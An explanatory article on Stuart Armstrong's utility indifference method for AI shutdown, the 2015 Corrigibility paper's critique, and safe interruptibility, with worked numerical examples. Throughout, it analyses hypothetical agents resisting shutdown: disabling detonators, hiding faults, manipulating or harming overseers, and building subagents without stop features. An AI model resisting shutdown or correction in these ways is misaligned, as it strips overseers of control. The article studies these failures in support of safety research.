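# Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference proposal for AI shutdown, and what its critics found

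## The off-switch problem and Armstrong's 2010 proposal

Utility indifference is a method for editing an artificial agent's goals so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Armstrong (2010) proposed it in *Utility indifference*, a five-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The method modifies the agent's utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. It changes only the numbers for outcomes in which the shutdown goes through, and leaves the agent's abilities and beliefs alone. Armstrong later extended the idea from shutdown to changes of goals. The method is part of the work on what researchers now call the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines this as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing,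 and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

### Why an agent would disable its off switch

The agents in this literature maximize expected utility. For each available action, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. For example, it would choose an even chance of 120 or 0, which has an expected utility of 60, over a certain 50. Saying that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something is shorthand for how it acts.

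The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect powerful systems to choose like this. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite its own code would look for such weaknesses and remove them, and would end up maximising expected utility. Not every result about shutdown depends on that prediction, since Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents.

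Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. Roboticists asked about safety often answer that they can always unplug the machine. But an unplugged robot plays no more chess, so the robot's utility function rates that future very low, and the robot has a reason to prevent it even without any fear of death. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since a pure chess function contains no penalty for murder. The same calculation leads the robot to protect its utility function, because a version of itself that also cared about checkers would play less chess.

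The argument doesn't depend on chess, because most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that is still running. Thornley illustrates this with a line from the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent doesn't need a robot body to act on the incentive, since it could make threats or promises, or copy itself to new servers.

A natural remedy is to give the agent a bonus for shutting down, but the bonus has to be exactly the right size. Roughly put, Thornley's first theorem is that an agent that cares whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to get the outcome it prefers. If the bonus is too small, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get it pressed. The right size changes as the agent's prospects change, and Armstrong's report offers a formula for finding it.

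### The detonator and the corrected utility

Armstrong begins with an AI whose motives its makers do not fully understand. They want it to cooperate with humanity, but in case it defects, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up. This precaution is weak because the AI can plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which would be only a slight extra difficulty for a sufficiently intelligent AI. If the AI valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection, however, it would gain nothing by interfering with the detonator. Since each additional step in a plan could go wrong, an AI that decided to defect would most likely leave the detonator alone.

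The direct way to arrange this is to give destruction the same utility as defection. But the designers would then need to know what defection is worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they would do better to set the value of defection to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method for the harder case, in which the utility function is too complicated for people to understand and nobody can say precisely what counts as defection.

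The solution places a chance event, X, between the button and the explosives. When the observer presses the button, a device makes a random measurement. With a probability p close to 1, X=1 and the signal gets through. Otherwise, X=0 and the signal is blocked. Because the signal can fail, every history leading up to the measurement has a possible world in which the explosives did not go off, and the agent's utility function already assigns that world a value. The designers can assign the same value to the corresponding worlds with an explosion, without understanding how the utility function produced it.

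In the formal version, a "world" w is a complete possible history, past and future, and u(w) is its original utility. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group E share the same history up to X. Each group then splits in two: E1 holds the worlds where X=1, and E0 those where X=0. Write U(E1) for the average utility of the worlds in E1, weighting each world by its probability, and U(E0) for the same average over E0. The corrected utility u′ is:

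- u′(w) = u(w), if X=0 in w or if X never takes place in w;
- u′(w) = u(w) − U(E1) + U(E0), if X=1 in w.

The amount U(E0) − U(E1) is the correction term: what the agent would have expected without the shutdown, minus what it expects with it.

The proof of indifference averages u′ over E1 and E0. The correction term is the same for every world in E1, so the average there is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). The utility function is unchanged in E0, so the average there is also U(E0). The expected utility of the whole group is therefore p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0), which does not depend on p. Up to the moment of X, the agent makes the same decisions whether the detonator is almost certain to work or almost certain to fail.

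Armstrong's final version groups worlds by history so that new information cannot upset the balance. His first, cruder idea was to take all the X=1 worlds together and raise their utilities by a single amount. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw. In an example with four equally likely worlds, two have X=0 and utilities of 2 and 0, and two have X=1 and utilities of 0 and 0. The crude correction raises both X=1 worlds to 1, so the averages match. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, the remaining worlds are worth 2 and 1, and the agent again has a reason to prevent the explosion. Under the final version, the X=1 world that shares a history with the world worth 2 gets a value of 2, and the other gets 0. Nothing the agent learns before X can rule out one half of a group without the other, because their histories are identical up to that point.

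An agent that cannot yet tell two histories apart can apply one correction to the merged group and refine it later. Armstrong proves that the refinement does not upset the earlier calculation, because X is independent of everything before it. The same result means that human overseers can use a rough, readable version of the utility function to check that the X=1 and X=0 sides of any collection of groups still have equal averages.

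### An illustration with numbers

These figures are invented for illustration. The agent gets a utility of 50 from cooperating, 80 from defecting successfully, and 0 from being destroyed. Disabling the detonator lowers its utility by 1. If the agent defects without disabling the detonator, the observer always presses the button, and the explosives go off with probability 0.999.

| Action | Unedited agent | Corrected agent |
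|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Disable the detonator, then defect | 79 | 79 |
| Defect and leave the detonator alone | 0.08 | 80 |

The unedited agent disables the detonator and defects, since open defection is worth only 0.001 × 80 = 0.08 to it. For the corrected agent, the world in which the signal fails is worth 80 and the world in which it gets through is worth 0, so the correction term is 80. Open defection is now worth 0.999 × (0 + 80) + 0.001 × 80 = 80. This exceeds 79, so the agent defects without disabling the detonator, and the explosives almost surely destroy it.

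The correction makes it possible to stop a defecting agent, but it doesn't discourage defection, and in one respect it makes matters worse. If the detonator were beyond the agent's reach, the unedited agent would cooperate, because cooperating would be worth 50 to it and defecting only 0.08. The corrected agent would still defect, because it is indifferent to the threat of destruction. Armstrong accepted this in a later online discussion. He suggested keeping the first set of explosives to protect people and adding a second, entirely separate set, to which the agent was not indifferent, to deter defection.

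The result also depends on the agent losing 1 unit of utility when it disables the detonator. Without that loss, the agent would value the two ways of defecting equally, and if it had some other use for the wiring, it would pull the wiring out. Indifference removes only one motive for interfering with the detonator and leaves any others in place.

### The chance event and the agent's beliefs

Armstrong recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that p stays constant. A very capable agent might be able to predict an ordinary coin toss. Prediction could also make U(E0) undefined, because U(E0) is an average and computing it means dividing by the probability that X=0. If the agent worked out in advance that X was certain to be 1, that probability would be zero, and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Armstrong allows that a coin toss in a chaotic environment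 might serve instead.

Since each group is worth U(E0) to the corrected agent, it chooses exactly like an agent that is certain the signal will never get through (X=0). The correction distorts only its values. Its beliefs remain accurate, and if asked to predict what will happen after the observer presses the button, it would put the chance of an explosion at 99.9 per cent.

A reader of LessWrong, the online forum where Armstrong presented the idea in 2010, asked whether designers could get the same behaviour more simply by giving the agent a prior probability of zero for X=1. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same but thought the method unwise. The agent would hold a false belief, and it might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would also still prefer X=0 to X=1, which would give it a motive to undo the tampering. If X=1 happened and did not destroy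 the agent, the agent would then have to make sense of an event it had considered impossible.

### Self-modification

An agent that can redesign itself might remove the correction. Armstrong treats the correction as a filter that turns one utility function into another, and observes that applying the filter a second time changes nothing, because the correction term is zero once the two averages are equal. Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to X. The hope is that an agent with such a function will only exchange it for another indifferent one. Omohundro's point about goal protection partly supports this, because the corrected function is an ordinary utility function and an agent that has it has the usual reasons to preserve it.

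Armstrong does not claim to have proved this, and he describes ways it could fail. Another agent might threaten to blow up any AI with a filtered utility function, which would make the filter a liability. The AI might also raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never takes place. The formula does not apply to those worlds, so the AI could satisfy it and still defeat its purpose. In practice, people are also unlikely to be able to sort all possible worlds into the right groups. The AI would be much better at this, but letting it do the sorting while it revises its own picture of the world could be dangerous.

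### Objections on LessWrong

The strongest challenge in the 2010 discussion came from a commenter who described a lottery ticket. The ticket loses 99 per cent of the time, for a utility of −1, and wins 1 per cent of the time, for a utility of 99, so its expected utility is zero. The commenter argued that an agent indifferent to dying should buy the ticket and arrange to die if the ticket loses. The agent then survives only if it wins, so surviving is worth 99. Because the agent is indifferent, dying is also worth 99, and it values the plan at 99 whatever the draw.

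After Armstrong's first answers, the commenter came back with a more careful version. The agent builds a helper and tells it to play a lottery that is drawn at 11 p.m. If the ticket loses, the helper must try to kill the agent; otherwise, it must pay in the winnings at 1 a.m. The agent then observes nothing until midnight, when it will find out whether anyone has tried to kill it. Armstrong's forum post had grouped together worlds that the agent could not tell apart by observation before X. Since the agent cannot see whether the ticket won, all the lottery outcomes fall into one group, and the ticket won in nearly all the worlds in that group where no one tries to kill the agent.

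Armstrong replied that the agent is indifferent only to the outcome of one particular event, X, not to dying in general. The technical report matches worlds by their actual history up to X, regardless of what the agent has seen. The most the helper can do is set off the detonator, and by then the draw is over and the ticket has lost in both the X=1 and X=0 worlds. The correction therefore raises the value of death after a loss to that of survival after a loss, which is −1. The whole plan is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, the same as not playing. The commenter conceded the point and attributed part of the confusion to the definition in terms of observations.

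The defence works only if the agent cannot influence X. Armstrong acknowledged that an agent able to manipulate the probabilities of quantum events could break the scheme. A 2015 version of the method that left out the chance event proved vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

Another commenter accepted the mathematics but doubted that the proposal would help much. The corrected agent ignores the explosives, but the observer might have a second button or a telephone, and the agent would still have reason to care about those. It would appear cooperative until it was strong enough to survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong largely agreed, saying that the explosives might make a little difference, perhaps by causing a delay, and that the example was not ideal. He preferred to apply the idea to an AI that only answers questions. If its answers passed through a quantum process with a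 tiny chance of erasing them before anyone read them, the same correction could make the AI indifferent to whether people read its answers, and so remove its motive for using them to manipulate people.

The most basic objection was that the method requires a utility function that someone can find and edit. One reader argued that a real AI's utility calculation would probably be spread across a huge number of inputs and internal steps, with no separate piece of code to filter. And if people could inspect the function, the argument went, they could check whether it favoured the outcomes they wanted. Armstrong answered that people can know what a utility function is without knowing whether it will lead to good results. The filter is much simpler than the function it acts on, and a small subroutine could apply it without anyone understanding what the function favours.

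That answers the second half of the complaint, but the first half stands because Armstrong assumes in his report that the designers have access to u and can change or check it. Developers now build the most capable systems with deep learning, an automated process of trial and error, and Thornley remarks that even the engineers who run the training have little idea what goes on inside these systems.

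## The 2015 "Corrigibility" paper and the two failures it found

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues kept the assumption that designers can write an agent's utility function themselves, and asked whether indifference would work even then. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the fourth was Armstrong. They called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent would let people switch it off and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety equipment, or at least report the damage, and anything it built would also be corrigible.

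Designers could try to get this behaviour by adding penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues rejected that approach because the agent would still gain from misleading people, and so would search for ways to do it that the penalty didn't define as deception. They compared adding penalties to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown, and indifference was their main candidate for achieving this.

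### A model with two actions and a button

The agent in the paper's model takes a first action, a1, then makes an observation, o, which tells it whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action, a2. It knows how likely each observation is after each first action, so it can predict how a1 will affect the chance of a press. It plans backwards: it works out the best second action for every situation it might face, then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility.

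The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and they don't fully trust it. U_S rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine these into one function, U, that meets five requirements, which the authors call desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
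3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents (other programs or machines under its control) and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The authors did not expect anyone to fit a real machine with this button. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction and simple enough to analyse exactly. The list has outlasted the formula they tested against it, and Nayebi (2026) uses a paraphrase of the list as a definition of corrigibility.

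### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The paper's first two theorems show that the agent will take an action that is worse under U_N to make a press less likely if the reward is low enough (Theorem 1), or more likely if the reward is high enough (Theorem 2).

Some invented figures illustrate both failures. Working honestly is worth 100 to the agent if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. Hiding its faults reduces the agent's utility by 1 and cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. Provoking the programmers also reduces its utility by 1, but raises the chance to 90 per cent.

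| Reward for shutting down | Work honestly | Hide faults | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |

Here the agent hides its faults if the reward is below 97.75 and provokes the programmers if it is above 100.25. As manipulation becomes easier, both limits move towards 100, which is what the agent can get without a press. Soares and colleagues considered the high-reward case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

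In this simple setting, the designers could set the reward at exactly 100. But they may not know the right figure when they build the agent. The right figure can also change. If the agent later wins a lottery, for example, a reward that used to be right will be too small.

### The correction term

The authors therefore let the reward vary, using a version of Armstrong's correction. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S + f(a1), where:

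f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The expression E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is the value of U_N that the agent expects after taking action a1 if nobody presses the button. The formula adds this amount to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down. It then subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, so that the agent gains nothing by causing one.

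When the agent chooses its second action, f is already fixed, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which one is best. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever U_S rates highest. This is Theorem 3, and it satisfies the first desideratum. It also means the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

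The expected value of U after a press is:

E[U_S | pressed; a1] + E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

Without a press, U equals U_N, so its expected value is the same. As in Armstrong's proof, the probability of a press drops out, and the agent chooses its first action to maximize E[U_N | not pressed; a1].

It follows directly that, of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher value of E[U_N | not pressed; a1] (Theorem 4). In the example above, the agent works honestly because 100 is more than 99, regardless of the chance of a press. Until it observes whether the button has been pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that believes nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). If nobody does, it continues to maximize U_N.

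An online explainer, *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, compares this to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one. The player should put all the money in the red box, which guarantees $100 whichever way the coin lands. Similarly, the corrected agent puts all its effort into the future in which it keeps running and none into being ready to shut down.

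### Subagents that will not stop

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project, with heavy machinery that will run on software the agent writes. The agent could write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the button. Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaving this feature out saves a little computing time, worth 0.01 under U_N, but that machinery that keeps running after a press causes a loss of 1,000 under U_S.

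| | With the stop feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Expected U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term | 100 | 1,100.01 |
| Corrected total if somebody presses | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent leaves the feature out. The correction term cancels the loss of 1,000 and adds the 0.01, so the agent scores higher even if somebody presses the button. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the gain under U_N and however large the loss under U_S. The agent would treat its own shutdown code the same way when rewriting itself. Making U_S harsher doesn't help, because the correction term grows to match.

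The formula therefore fails the fourth desideratum completely. The agent has no incentive to build unstoppable machines, and it would be indifferent to including a stop feature if doing so took no effort or resources. But it would leave the feature out if including it were even slightly inconvenient.

### Managing the news

The other failure comes from counting only the cases in which nobody presses the button. In the paper's example, someone tosses a fair coin, and U_N gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can either watch the toss or first build a tiny arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

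If the agent only watches, the coin is equally likely to land either way when nobody presses the button, so the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 1 × 10 = 10 and therefore builds the arm. The coin is still fair, and the arm will shut the agent down half the time, but the correction term then gives the agent the same utility as if the coin had landed heads.

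This violates the third desideratum, and the reverse case violates the second. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises the expected value to 5, so the agent removes a mechanism that would have shut it down. Theorem 4 does not rule this out. The agent gains nothing by changing the overall chance of a press, but it can gain by changing which outcomes coincide with a press.

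Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticize evidential decision theory. That theory rates an action by the outcomes one should expect on learning that one has taken it, even if the action does not cause them. The agent makes the same mistake when it treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as a way of preventing bad luck.

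The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. The lottery trick that failed against Armstrong's 2010 method works here. An agent with a ticket could build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, and it would value this plan as highly as a certain win. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper, calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

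The toy arm is harmless, but an agent in the real world could use people instead of an arm. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever events went badly, so that the programmers would shut it down only then. If it expected them to shut it down after news that scored very high under U_N, it would have an incentive to change the programmers.

### The chance event and the bet on it

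The paper's formula uses the button press where Armstrong used X, the chance event that decides whether the shutdown signal gets through. This matters because an agent can often influence whether people press a button.

A short note called *Indifference utility functions* gives Armstrong's version in similar notation. The agent follows U_N unless somebody presses the button and the signal also gets through. In that case it follows U_S plus this correction:

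E[U_N | pressed, X=0] − E[U_S | pressed, X=1]

With this correction, the agent gains nothing by using the arm. If the coin lands heads, nobody presses the button and the agent gets 10. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction gives the agent what it would have expected if the signal had failed after that press, which is 0 because the coin would still have landed tails. The plan is therefore worth 5, the same as watching. The lottery trick fails for the same reason, provided the agent cannot influence X. If it could influence X, it would make sure somebody pressed the button and then arrange for the signal to get through unless its ticket won.

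But the agent still acts as if X=1 were impossible, and Soares and colleagues note that this leads it to take bad gambles. Suppose it has $1 million and the signal fails once in a thousand times. It promises a businessperson that it will have its shutdown button pressed, and offers a bet. If the signal gets through, the businessperson receives the $1 million, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays the agent $10 million. The businessperson expects to gain 0.999 × $1 million − 0.001 × $10 million = $989,000 and accepts. The agent values the deal as a certain gain of $10 million, and almost certainly loses everything. Armstrong had identified the cause in a comment under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, his 2010 forum post. The agent counts a reward promised for X=0 even if X=1, but never counts one promised for X=1.

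The 2015 formula leads to equally bad bets on whether someone will press the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a later forum post, describes an agent whose U_N counts paperclips. However likely a press is, the agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

The post also contains a proof that no other formula could remove the problem while keeping this kind of indifference. The proof involves two conditions. The first is that when two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The second is that when one action is better than another whether or not the event happens, the agent prefers it, even if the choice between them affects how likely the event is.

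In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A correct bet pays 1. The courier always urges the local king to surrender, which cuts that country's chance of winning to 10 per cent, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. If he is going to Northland, the agent should bet on Southland, because that bet is worth 0.8 on average and a bet on Northland is worth 0.1. But sending the Southland bet to Southland would save the fee whichever country won, so the second condition requires the agent to send it there. Southland will then probably lose, so the agent should bet on Northland, and that bet is cheaper to send to Northland. The agent's preferences are therefore circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller.

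### Whether the chance event keeps subagents stoppable

Soares and colleagues also state, without giving an argument, that Armstrong's version avoids the problem with subagents. The formula does not support this. After a press, the signal either fails, in which case the agent follows U_N, or gets through, in which case it expects:

E[U_S | pressed, X=1] + E[U_N | pressed, X=0] − E[U_S | pressed, X=1] = E[U_N | pressed, X=0]

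U_S cancels here, as it does in the paper's formula. If leaving out the stop feature is worth an extra 0.01 under U_N whenever the signal fails or nobody presses the button, the agent will leave it out, whatever value U_S assigns to runaway machinery.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), written for the same workshop, adapted the method to agents that switch from one utility function to another, and kept the chance event. One of its proofs uses this cancellation to show that before the switch, the agent doesn't care how well it will do by its new function. Armstrong acknowledged that such an agent might not preserve the machinery for changing its goals, and might build subagents without it. The agent would also be willing to give up any amount of future value for a tiny gain now. Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference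 requires it, but he allowed that it might be undesirable. He thought a small tweak might resolve the problems raised in the joint paper, but did not say what it would be.

### The authors' verdict

"Corrigibility" suggests that managing the news might be fixable if the agent reasoned counterfactually, considering what would happen if nobody pressed the button instead of looking only at the cases in which nobody does. Other researchers later developed this idea into causal indifference. The paper is less hopeful about the subagent problem, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is "fairly central" to the method. It suggests that a solution might even require giving up utility maximization, although it was unclear what could replace it.

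"Corrigibility" also points out that the shutdown utility function, U_S, would be difficult to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped its machinery at once. If it had to dismantle everything first, parts of it would need to keep running for hours or days.

Even with a perfect U_S, the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict. If maximizing U_N "otherwise" means acting exactly like a U_N-maximizer until somebody presses the button, the agent must take every gain in U_N, including the 0.01 from leaving out the stop feature. To keep its subagents stoppable, it must give up some of those gains, and the authors could not say how many. Requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would not work either, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

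## How Armstrong extended the idea, 2015 to 2018

Designers may want to replace an agent's goals as well as shut it down, and an agent that maximizes its present utility function has a reason to interfere with either. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong describes an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be what is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. Suppose it knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because 1.5 is more than 1, it avoids asking.

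Armstrong worked out a condition that rules this out. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each view later must equal the probability it gives that view now, and this must also hold conditional on any fact. He did not know how to build an agent that met the condition, so he adapted utility indifference instead.

### From shutdown to any change of goals

The agent starts with a utility function u and may receive a signal to change to another, v. As in 2010, a chance event almost always lets the signal through. If it does, the agent's utility becomes:

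v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

Here "change" means the signal gets through, and "no change" means the chance event blocks it permanently. Shutdown is the case where u is U_N and v is U_S.

Before the change, the agent expects the first two terms to cancel, which leaves E(u | no change). It therefore plans as if it will follow u forever. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that can raise u by one amount now or by a larger amount later, after its goals change. The agent waits for the larger amount but never collects it, because by then it is following v. After the change, the two correction terms are constants, so the agent fully pursues v. Designers can repeat the procedure with a new pair of constants each time.

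The agent is indifferent only to goal changes made through the approved signal, and it still resists attempts to change its goals any other way. Armstrong acknowledged that it might take the button apart if it needed the raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

### Safely interruptible agents

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to reinforcement learning in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider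 the outdoor work more important.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, rather than as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted while it learns, its own policy converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), describes safe interruptibility as a separate part of corrigibility from utility indifference, which concerns changes to an agent's goals.

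Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets, where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards and s′ is the new situation:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest value of Q(s′, a′) for any action a′
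- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

If someone forces an agent's next action, Sarsa uses the estimated value of that action to update the value of the previous one, while Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best action available.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move back and forth between two places and earn 1 at every step. In the second place, an interruption can force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to move, whereas Sarsa learns to stay and so avoids the place where people can interrupt it.

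A small fix is enough for Sarsa. After an interruption, it updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, showed that this change follows the same pattern as the correction for goals. In both cases, the agent receives the value it expected under the old arrangement minus the value it expects under the new one. For Q-learning, the two values are equal, so the correction is zero.

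The proofs require the probability that an interruption takes effect to start below 1 and rise slowly, because an agent that people always interrupt in a certain situation can't explore what comes after it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow would still let the agent ignore one interruption in a hundred after 10,000 visits to the same situation. That failure rate may be acceptable in training, but it would make the button a poor emergency stop.

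Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, concluded that a suitable method for a given type of agent is usually not too hard to find. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether it extends to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that includes an off switch, classifies policy gradient methods of this kind as unsafe without modification.

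The larger gap is that safe interruptibility doesn't stop an agent that foresees its first interruption from preventing it. According to an entry in Arbital, an online reference work, safe interruptibility changes only what an agent learns from an interruption that has happened. An agent that could rewrite itself would also have no reason to keep the code that makes it interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong's proofs don't cover self-modification.

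### Pressed but blocked

Armstrong later listed the versions of indifference he knew of in a forum post, *All the indifference designs*, and acknowledged a flaw in his original version. Its correction uses worlds in which people press the button but the chance event blocks the signal, when it should compensate the agent for losing a world in which people never wanted to press the button. People who have tried and failed to stop a machine behave very differently from people who are content to let it run.

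Suppose, for example, that the agent expects 100 under U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it and the signal fails, the agent expects only 40, because people will try to stop it by other means. The correction makes a successful shutdown worth 40 as well. The agent is then indifferent to whether the signal gets through, but it would give up almost 60 to prevent the press. In *The best value indifference method so far*, Armstrong recognized that expecting such resistance might lead the agent to manipulate people.

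Armstrong proposed an alternative in *Translation "counterfactual"*. Suppose a button has an even chance of being pressed, and the agent should follow one reward function if it is pressed and another if it isn't. If the agent then raises the chance of a press to 3/4, it will still follow each reward function with probability 1/2, because it will respond to only two-thirds of the presses and act as if the rest hadn't happened. The agent gains nothing by changing the odds, and it doesn't need to treat any event as impossible. But if a press were a command to shut down, an agent that had raised the odds this way would ignore a third of the commands. Armstrong acknowledged the general problem that the agent could end up with a different reward function from the one people intended.

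### Unriggable events and the wristband robot

Armstrong drew this work together in a paper that he posted alone in December 2017 and revised with Xavier O'Rourke in June 2018. It covers agents that maximize reward and may see only part of their environment. Armstrong and O'Rourke separate three goals that earlier work had tended to run together:

- making an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the event's probability
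- effective disbelief, which means making an agent act as if an event could never happen
- seamless transition, which means moving an agent from one reward to another without it preparing for the change

They offer three methods for the first goal (compound rewards, policy counterfactuals and causal counterfactuals) and one for each of the others.

A compound reward, I × R1 + (1 − I) × R0, gives the agent R1 if an event happens (I = 1) and R0 if it doesn't (I = 0). The agent can't manipulate the odds if the event is unriggable, meaning that at every point, the expected value of I is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. A distant radioactive decay would be unriggable, but most events that designers care about, including button presses, would not.

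The running example is a robot that gives wristbands to attendees who are mature enough to drink, and later serves the drinks. Half the attendees look mature, and appearance is accurate two times in three. One time in a hundred, a human checks the attendee's ID. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects it by adding or removing the wristband, and the robot loses 1 point. The robot can also determine an attendee's maturity itself, but it loses 1 point for doing so. When serving drinks, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

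If the robot decides by looks, it makes a mistake a third of the time and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so it loses 1/300 on average. Half the attendees get wristbands, so it gains 1/2 on average from drinks. Its total is 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, half are mistakes, and the human catches a mistake in 1/200 of all cases. In those cases the robot loses 1 and can't profitably serve a drink. In all other cases it gains 1, so its total is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. Its drinks reward is a compound reward that depends on a riggable event.

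The policy counterfactual replaces that event with what would have happened if the robot had followed a fixed default policy from the start. The robot's actions cannot change what would have happened, though they may give the robot evidence about it. If the default policy gives wristbands to all mature attendees and no one else, the drinks reward depends on whether the attendee is mature. Handing a wristband to someone who looks immature no longer makes that person worth serving, and it risks the penalty.

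The causal counterfactual makes each reward depend on a separate unriggable event. In the example, the robot gains 1 for serving someone whom a human has checked and found mature, and loses 1 for serving someone whom a human has checked and found immature. Serving anyone else earns 0. The robot can't affect how often either event occurs, so when it hands out wristbands, only the penalty matters, and it judges attendees by their appearance. Later, if it sees a wristband, it knows that no human found the attendee immature, so it serves the drink.

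This method derives from the 2010 chance event and has the same weakness. In the 2017 version of the paper, Armstrong considers a button that one quantum event can force down and another, equally likely, can hold up. Even if the agent knows that a human wants to press the button, it will devote half its effort to the world where the human tries and fails.

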